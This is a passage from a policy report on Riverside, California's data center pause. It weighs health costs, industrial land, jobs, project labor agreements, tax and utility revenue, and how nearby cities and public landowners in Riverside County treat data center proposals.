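The health costs appear to be worse in much of the country than in California. *Health-Informed Computing* (2024) projects that American data centers could contribute to 1,300 deaths and more than $20 billion in health costs in 2028 if the industry grows quickly. The Next 10 report's highest projection for California that year is $267 million, a little over 1% of the national figure, but the state accounted for about 6% of U.S. data center electricity use in 2023. The two estimates may differ in method, but California's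 cleaner grid probably explains a good part of the gap.

### Industrial land

Large industrial sites are scarce in Riverside. The city has about 38 million square feet of industrial space, and a 2025 real estate report put the vacancy rate at 3%, according to The Riverside Record. That leaves roughly 1.1 million square feet empty, less than one of the largest data centers would occupy. A 250,000-square-foot data center would take more than a fifth of that space, while a truck-sized one could fit in a corner of an existing property.

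Most large data centers would need a new building, so the supply of big parcels matters more than the vacancy rate. During the January debate on warehouses, Conder said staff had identified only seven sites in the city that could hold a warehouse larger than 300,000 square feet under the new rules. He argued that under those rules the city would lose jobs for the sake of "seven little lots". The shortage of large sites also helps explain why other officials do not want a data center on one of them.

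Riverside has other plans for its industrial land. City Manager Mike Futrell told a real estate forum in January that the city wanted manufacturers in high technology, green technology and aerospace, which need large buildings but bring fewer trucks than warehouses. Coachella gave a similar reason for its ban. Its community development director, Kendra Reif, said the city wanted to keep industrial land for uses with "greater job creation", according to KVCR News' *Coachella inches toward ban on data centers* (2026). Coachella's ordinance exempts small data centers, which suggests that the city was mainly concerned about the land large campuses would use.

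The warehouse rules, which the council adopted on January 27, 2026, set the maximum size of a warehouse by its distance from homes, schools, parks and similar places:

| Distance from homes, schools or parks | Largest warehouse allowed |
|---|---|
| Less than 200 feet | 10,000 square feet |
| 200 to 800 feet | 100,000 square feet |
| 800 to 1,500 feet | 400,000 square feet |
| More than 1,500 feet | Can exceed 400,000 square feet, depending on the lot |

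Riverside also limits warehouses over 400,000 square feet to the General Industrial zone. The rules make some large parcels less useful to warehouse developers, which could leave more land for the manufacturers the city wants. The rules could also make those parcels easier for a data center company to buy if the council lifts the prohibition.

Riverside's warehouse rules might not apply to a data center, which might qualify for the exemption for technology uses. The Raincross Gazette reported that staff deliberately separated warehouse standards from standards for other industrial uses. If the city later allowed data centers as a technology use without writing new standards, a company might be able to build a 300,000-square-foot data center closer to homes than the city would allow a warehouse of the same size.

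The requirement for a health study has a similar gap. A warehouse within 1,000 feet of homes or schools needs one if it generates at least 150 truck trips a day. A data center would have few truck trips, so it could avoid the study even with dozens of diesel generators. The working group could recommend applying the same distance limits to data centers and requiring a health study above a set generator capacity. A truck-sized unit would then face little extra review, while a 50-megawatt project would have to study how its emissions would affect the air its neighbors breathe.

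## Jobs, revenue and whether projects would move to nearby cities

Riverside lost no identified jobs to the resolution because, as Hernandez reported in October, no data center application was pending. The unions' warning that a pause would send construction work to neighboring cities was therefore a prediction about future projects. Its accuracy depends on how much work a data center creates and whether a neighboring city would accept a project that Riverside turned away.

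### Construction work

Building a data center takes many more people than running one. Bahar and Wright report in *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets* that more than 1,300 people worked on construction at the peak at Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, and that the finished site has created more than 300 operations jobs. Meta invested more than $2.5 billion there, so these figures are useful only for estimating jobs at very large projects.

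Chmura, a labor market consultancy, cites an estimate that building a data center takes about 0.7 to 2 workers per megawatt at the busiest point.

| Size of data center | Construction workers at the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.5 MW | 1 at most |
| 5 MW | 4 to 10 |
| 50 MW | 35 to 100 |
| 100 MW | 70 to 200 |

The first row is too literal, because even a factory-built unit needs a few workers to pour a concrete pad and connect the power. The estimates for large data centers may also be low. AI Coachella Valley (2026), an unsigned local website, lists a developer's claim of 1,688 construction jobs for a 950,000-square-foot data center in Imperial County. At the same rate per square foot, the 50-megawatt project in Monterey Park would have employed about 440 construction workers.

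Part of the gap may exist because a developer may count everyone who works on the site at any point in the project, while a peak figure includes only those there at the busiest moment. For a 50-megawatt data center, a few dozen to a few hundred workers seems a reasonable range.

The truck-sized data center Conder described would put little strain on the city's power or water, but it would also give construction workers almost nothing to do, which is a problem for his alliance with the unions. The projects that would employ many electricians and pipefitters are the large ones, which Mill said the city could not afford.

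The work pays well, but electricians move to another site when the job ends. The apprentice electrician Hsu interviewed in northern Virginia earned $43 an hour, or about $89,000 a year at 40 hours a week. With time and a half for overtime, a 60-hour week would pay about $3,000. Wages in Riverside could differ.

A temporary halt might not delay this work by much. Pittsburg approved its data center in November 2024, but the developer had not applied for a building permit when CBS News reported on the opposition in 2026. In Riverside, a 100-megawatt project would have to wait for the second grid connection, which will not help meet a summer peak in demand until 2030. If the working group finishes in October 2027 and the council changes the code soon afterward, a developer could still build in 2028 and 2029. The cost to construction workers would grow if the council took longer to decide.

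### Permanent jobs and the local economy

The best recent estimate of lasting employment is fairly small. *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a Brookings research brief by Bahar and Wright, found that a typical county gains roughly 100 to 200 jobs after its first large data center opens. Employment rose by 56% in data processing over the first decade and by 43% in telecommunications. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5%.

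The brief revises the much more favorable results of an earlier analysis. *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets* found that private employment rose by 4 to 5% over five or six years, construction employment by 11%, and wages by 3 to 4%. It compared counties that received a data center with similar counties that never did. The brief uses about twice as many facilities and compares places where companies built data centers with places where they announced a project and then canceled it.

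The new comparison, with counties where a data center was canceled, is more convincing because companies tend to choose counties that are already growing. A county that nearly got a data center probably had the same cheap land, available power and recent growth as one that did. But the comparison relies on only 52 canceled projects, and some companies may have canceled because the local economy was getting worse.

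Fortune (2026) describes another study that found larger gains. The researchers compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by about 0.9% in the first three years and 3.5% in the longer term, and wages eventually rose by about 5%. The gains were more likely where construction contractors and other businesses were already nearby, which would favor the Riverside area after decades of warehouse building.

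But the percentages do not apply well to a county as large as Riverside. It has roughly 800,000 jobs, so a 3.5% increase would be about 28,000, far more than one data center could plausibly create. The estimate of 100 to 200 jobs is a better starting point, though it covers a whole county over several years. Some of those workers would live or work outside the city.

The type of data center also affects how many jobs it brings. Bahar and Wright separate hyperscale data centers, which companies such as Amazon and Google build for their own computing, from colocation facilities, whose owners rent space to other companies. Both types added data processing jobs, but only hyperscale centers were followed by growth in telecommunications. A colocation tenant may have no local staff. Riverside has so little vacant industrial space that it would have trouble finding land for a hyperscale campus, so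 it might attract colocation facilities, which employ fewer people.

Over a long enough period, the permanent jobs can still provide more total work than construction. If Meta's Nebraska site took three years to build and the average workforce was half the peak, construction would have provided about 1,950 person-years of work. At that rate, 300 permanent employees would match it in six and a half years. Most of the later work would go to technicians, engineers and security guards, though the building trades would get some maintenance and upgrades.

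Whether 100 permanent jobs would be worth the land depends on what else could go there. Lightcast's *Data centers and the local workforce* estimates that 100 permanent data center jobs add $8.2 million to local earnings, including the effects on other businesses, and $673,000 in taxes on production and imports. The consultancy calls the return "good but not exceptional" and recommends comparing it with plausible alternatives. Riverside would prefer manufacturers on its few large industrial sites, and building their factories would also employ the building trades, but a data center looks better if the land would otherwise stay empty.

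### How a project labor agreement secures union work

Even if the council allowed a large data center, union members might not build it. A private developer can normally hire any licensed contractor, union or nonunion, from Riverside or elsewhere.

Unions can change this with a project labor agreement, a contract for a single construction project that they sign with the developer or its main contractor before hiring begins. A typical agreement sets wages and benefits for every contractor on the site, requires contractors to hire through union halls, and forbids strikes and lockouts until the project is finished. Nonunion companies can usually bid for the work if they accept the same terms. An agreement can also reserve places for apprentices or give local residents priority in hiring, which would address Riverside's interest in jobs for its own people.

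The council cannot promise this work without a signed agreement, and federal labor law limits its power to demand one. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles could not require a taxi company to settle a labor dispute in order to renew its franchise. In 1993 the court let a Massachusetts agency require a project labor agreement for the cleanup of Boston Harbor, because the agency was paying for the work and could set terms as a private owner would.

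A city reviewing a private data center is mostly acting as a regulator, so a rule requiring a project labor agreement for every permit would risk a lawsuit. Riverside would have a stronger legal case for requiring one if it leased the land to the developer. Its utility could also seek an agreement for any substation or power lines it built itself. State law requires contractors to pay prevailing wages, which are often close to union rates, on many private projects that receive public money.

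A developer can also voluntarily offer a labor agreement to gain the unions' support. The city could then include it in a development agreement, a contract that protects a project from later zoning changes in return for community benefits. This is probably the most practical way to turn Mill's request to involve labor into jobs.

San Diego's council has asked for project labor agreements in its future data center rules. KPBS reported that the city plans to amend its land development code next year, so it has not yet had to decide how to enforce this. Riverside's working group could wait to see whether San Diego requires the agreements or offers incentives for them.

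### What the city would earn

Developers' revenue forecasts can sound large because they usually combine the shares of several governments. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, the developer of a proposed 950,000-square-foot data center in Imperial County, forecasts that the project would generate $28.75 million a year in property tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Residents speak out against proposed data center in Imperial County*.

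California's basic property tax is 1% of assessed value, so the forecast implies that the building, land and equipment would be worth about $2.9 billion. The county collects the tax and divides it among schools, the city, the county and special districts. A city's share varies by neighborhood. If Riverside received 12%, an assumed figure, a project of the same value would bring it about $3.5 million a year.

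Schools receive a large share of property tax, but most California districts would not gain much because the state guarantees them a certain amount of funding and reduces its own contribution as local property tax rises. Much of the benefit would go to the state budget.

The revenue would also be hard to sustain. Assessors reduce the value of servers each year, by most of the original amount within about five years, so the tax stays high only if the company keeps buying new equipment. A building's assessed value normally holds steady or rises by up to 2% a year.

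A company pays most of the sales tax up front, when it buys the equipment. Riverside's own one-cent sales tax would bring in $1 million for every $100 million of servers delivered to the city. The city could receive up to another $1 million from the basic local tax. For large purchases shipped from outside California, the basic tax generally goes to the city where the buyer first uses the equipment. If the seller is in California, it may go to another city.

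Electricity sales could be the city's largest continuing source of revenue from data centers. Riverside's charter lets the city transfer up to 11.5% of its electric utility's revenue to the general fund, which pays for services such as police and parks. A city served by Southern California Edison has no such transfer.

The table applies these rules to a hypothetical 50-megawatt data center with a $500 million building and $500 million of servers. It assumes that the city gets 12% of the property tax, the data center runs at full power all year, and electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

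| Source | What the company pays | What the city's general fund could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax, first year | $10 million | $1.2 million |
| Sales tax on the first servers | About $44 million, once | $5 million to $10 million, once |
| Electric bills | About $53 million a year | Up to $6 million a year |

If the company kept the same servers for five years and they lost 80% of their value, its property tax would fall to about $6.5 million and the city's share to less than $800,000. Replacing the servers would restore the property tax and bring in sales tax again. A half-megawatt data center built and equipped at the same cost per megawatt would at first contribute a hundredth as much, about $72,000 a year from property tax and electricity.

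These amounts are before costs, and the utility would spend most of the company's $53 million on power, equipment and staff. If the council set the rate too low, other customers could be paying for part of the general fund's gain.

The example also shows why Loudoun County, Virginia, the union electricians' favorite case, is a poor guide to what Riverside would earn. Loudoun taxes computer equipment at roughly 4% of its assessed value, about four times California's basic rate, and the county government keeps the money and funds its own schools. But the state of Virginia gave up an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year through a sales tax exemption meant to attract data centers, according to Bahar and Wright.

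The prospect of jobs and revenue has not persuaded other cities in Riverside County to accept data centers. Coachella's former partner, Stronghold Power Systems, said the first phase of its campus could produce $54 million a year in public revenue, including money for schools and the local water district, according to KVCR's *Coachella becomes second California city to ban data centers as opposition swells* (2026). Coachella's council banned data centers anyway. In Indio, Councilmember Oscar Ortiz acknowledged the potential construction jobs and tax revenue but said the environmental risks outweighed them. Perris's planning commission unanimously reached a similar conclusion.

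### What nearby governments have done

Few of the governments around Riverside have shown any interest in taking the data centers it turns away. If they did take them, the city could lose this revenue to its neighbors and still get some of the pollution. The table gives each government's latest reported position as of early December 2026.

| Place | Borders Riverside | Policy on data centers | Latest reported step |
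|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Valley | Yes | 45-day moratorium, with a permanent ban in preparation | Adopted November 17, 2026 |
| Corona, Norco, Jurupa Valley and Colton | Yes | No specific action reported | None by early December 2026 |
| Grand Terrace | Yes | Not known | Not known |
| Unincorporated Riverside County | Yes | Not an allowed use | County statement, October 2026 |
| Coachella | No | Permanent ban, with exceptions for some small facilities | Adopted August 26, 2026 |
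| Perris | No | Permanent ban, including edge data centers | Adopted October 13, 2026 |
| Palm Springs | No | Moratorium, up to two years in total | Extended September 30, 2026 |
| Desert Hot Springs | No | Moratorium, two years in total | Extended July 7, 2026 |
| Indio | No | Moratorium extended for up to one year, with a permanent ban ordered | In place October 12, 2026 |
| Lake Elsinore | No | Moratorium, one year in total | Extended October 6, 2026 |

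Moreno Valley is the neighboring city that changed its position most recently. Riverside's vote did not cause the change, because Moreno Valley's council was already leaning toward a moratorium in September. Data centers were already illegal there before the moratorium, and a developer would have needed changes to both the general plan and the zoning code to build one. At a September workshop, the city attorney, Steven Quintanilla, said that if someone applied to build a data center, "we would just reject it," according to KVCR's *Moreno Valley holds workshop on pros and cons of data centers* (2026).

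Data centers may be prohibited in Corona, Norco, Jurupa Valley and Colton even though no action has been reported there, because many zoning codes prohibit any use they do not list. The Palm Springs Post's *Palm Springs joins other valley cities in temporary ban on data centers* describes the same rule in that city, where staff said data centers were "arguably" prohibited before the council adopted its moratorium. A developer would have to check each city's code and ask the planning department how it treats unlisted uses.

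The county's position is similar to Riverside's. The county told Ramirez that its land use ordinance does not list data centers as an allowed use and that the Board of Supervisors had not ordered any work to change this. Developers had made general inquiries but filed no formal applications. Supervisor V. Manuel Perez said his office had "administratively decided" on a moratorium and was not meeting with data center developers. His policy does not bind the county, but it would discourage a company looking for support in his district.

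### What became of earlier pauses

Six cities in Riverside County have adopted moratoriums on data centers, but only Coachella has replaced its moratorium with a permanent rule. It adopted a 45-day pause in June and the permanent ordinance on August 26. Ramirez (2026) reported in *Coachella, Palm Springs Take Action On Data Centers* that the ordinance was due to take effect 30 days after the vote. Perris adopted its ban without a moratorium first.

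None of the six has replaced its moratorium with rules that allow data centers. Some still could, because the oldest remaining moratoriums, in Indio and Desert Hot Springs, began only in June. Cities that want a ban can also finish sooner, because a ban is easier to write than standards for noise, water and power.

Indio may be the next city to turn its moratorium into a ban. In July its council extended the moratorium by 90 days and told staff to draft a permanent ban covering every zone. The Riverside Record reported that staff expected the ban to take effect in late October or early November and would seek another extension if the schedule slipped. By mid-October the council had extended the moratorium for up to a year, which suggests the schedule had slipped.

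Palm Springs is the most likely to allow some data centers. Its planning director, Chris Hadwin, said staff had defined data centers and added them to a draft table of zones that might allow them. Ramirez reported that the city intends to lift the moratorium when it adopts its new zoning code, which Hadwin hoped to finish in the first half of 2027. Riverside's working group could still be meeting then and could study Palm Springs as a nearby example.

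Desert Hot Springs extended its moratorium to two years and ordered a study at the request of Mayor Scott Matas. The Riverside Record quotes Matas calling the process "a little backwards," because the city had declared a halt urgent without receiving an application or studying the effects. His complaint resembles Conder's, but he voted for the extension.

Lake Elsinore has the county's clearest case of a developer giving up a data center while keeping the rest of its project. The developer of the Elsinore Heights Industrial Project had included a data center as an option but asked to withdraw it after residents objected. A councilmember announced the request at the August meeting where the council adopted its moratorium, according to Ramirez (2026), in *Lake Elsinore Extends Data Center Moratorium To 1 Year*. The industrial buildings could still provide construction jobs, so the net loss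 of work was smaller than the data center's own jobs figure would suggest.

### Where a developer could go instead

The nearby cases do not show developers leaving one city and building in the next, which makes the unions' prediction harder to test. Riverside, Indio and Desert Hot Springs had no applicants who could have moved. Stronghold kept opposing Coachella's decision. In Imperial County, the board of supervisors froze approvals for 45 days in June, and the developer, Sebastian Rucci, said he planned to challenge the freeze in court, according to KPBS's *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (2026). A company may look for another site without announcing it, so these cases cannot rule out that some projects will move.

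Pauses can also spread from one city to the next, so a developer turned away by one city may find its neighbors wary too. Indio began considering its restrictions after hundreds of people protested against the proposed campus in neighboring Coachella. In Northern California, Morgan Hill adopted a moratorium on August 26 and neighboring Gilroy followed on September 14, according to the Gilroy Dispatch's *Gilroy City Council adopts moratorium on new data centers*. At the Perris hearing in October, Karla Cervantes, founder of the Mead Valley Coalition for Clean Air, said that such decisions "have a domino effect".

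Projects could still move to Corona, Norco, Jurupa Valley or Colton, or to Grand Terrace and the many other cities in Riverside and San Bernardino counties not in the table, but developers would also need land and power there. Bahar and Wright found that hyperscale companies choose sites mainly for electricity, land and fiber connections, and that tax incentives matter little to them. A large project might have gone elsewhere even if Riverside had allowed it, because the city has few large parcels and will have only one grid connection until late 2029.

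The operator of a small data center would have more choice of location, because the facility can fit into an existing building and needs little power. The operator might prefer Riverside in order to be near customers there. If the data center moved to Corona, Riverside would lose a little revenue and a few jobs.

A developer could also ask a city to annex unincorporated land, bringing it inside the city's boundaries. The county's Local Agency Formation Commission would have to approve the annexation. Craig and Henderson (2026) told the commission in *Discussion on LAFCO's Role in Addressing Annexations Involving Data Center Development Projects* that it cannot make land use decisions or impose a moratorium. The city normally has to choose the land's future zoning before the annexation and keep that zoning for at least two years. After that, it could rezone the land to allow a data center,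 and the commission might not find out.

Annexation would be a slow way around Riverside's prohibition, and the annexing city would have to want the project. Craig and Henderson were more worried about annexations that weren't tied to a specific development. Several cities had recently proposed such annexations, and the commission could not predict what someone might build on the land years later.

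Even if a project moved to a neighboring city, Riverside's construction workers might not lose much. They could commute to a site in Corona or Jurupa Valley, and a union hall that covers the whole area could send the same members to either city. Riverside's government would lose the tax and utility revenue. Workers would lose more if every nearby city refused the project and the developer went to Arizona or dropped it. The unions would then be right that restrictions reduce their members' work, though wrong about where the project would go.

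At a hearing on the Imperial County project, a speaker named Jose Garcia said many construction workers were growing desperate for jobs and worried about providing for their children.

### The Perris fairgrounds and other public land

Government land could give developers another way around local restrictions. The nearest active proposal is Global Stack's plan for the state fairgrounds in Perris. The board of the 46th District Agricultural Association, which runs the fairgrounds, has allowed the company to explore the project.

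The board has not approved construction. Its chief executive, Russell Vandenberg, said Global Stack first had to consult regulators, present its plans, hear from the public and win the board's approval. KVCR's *Perris fairgrounds project including small data center still in early stages* reports that the data center would be about the size of a shipping container. Vandenberg described it as a minor part of a plan that also includes an expanded parking lot and a helipad.

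More than 100 people came to a fairgrounds board meeting, and many residents were concerned about water and electricity. One speaker, Mark Kakulas, objected to what he called a 100-year deal for a private data center at a site meant for agriculture, entertainment, education and recreation. Global Stack says it wants to build similar data centers at fairgrounds across California and that they would provide income for the fairgrounds.

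Perris's ban covers edge data centers, so the company could not put the same facility on land the city regulates. Ramirez reported that some residents at the October hearing asked the council to write to the fairgrounds board opposing the project, which the council could do even though it has no power over the fairgrounds land.

The county said its own zoning generally does not apply to state property either. The exception is private activity unrelated to a public purpose or to the purpose of the property. As far as the county could tell, the Global Stack project would not fall within that exception because it would support emergency services and the parking structure. If the company later used most of its computers for ordinary commercial customers, opponents would have a stronger argument that local zoning should apply.

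A container-sized data center would create few construction jobs, though the parking lot and helipad would add some. Federal land could hold a much larger data center. The 400-megawatt one that prompted San Diego's moratorium was one idea for a 70-acre Navy site, where the developer was also considering shops, a medical center and a university campus. At the rate Chmura cites, a data center of that size would employ 280 to 800 construction workers at peak. The Navy and its developer would have a large say in whether it was built, and the unions could seek a project labor agreement from them directly.
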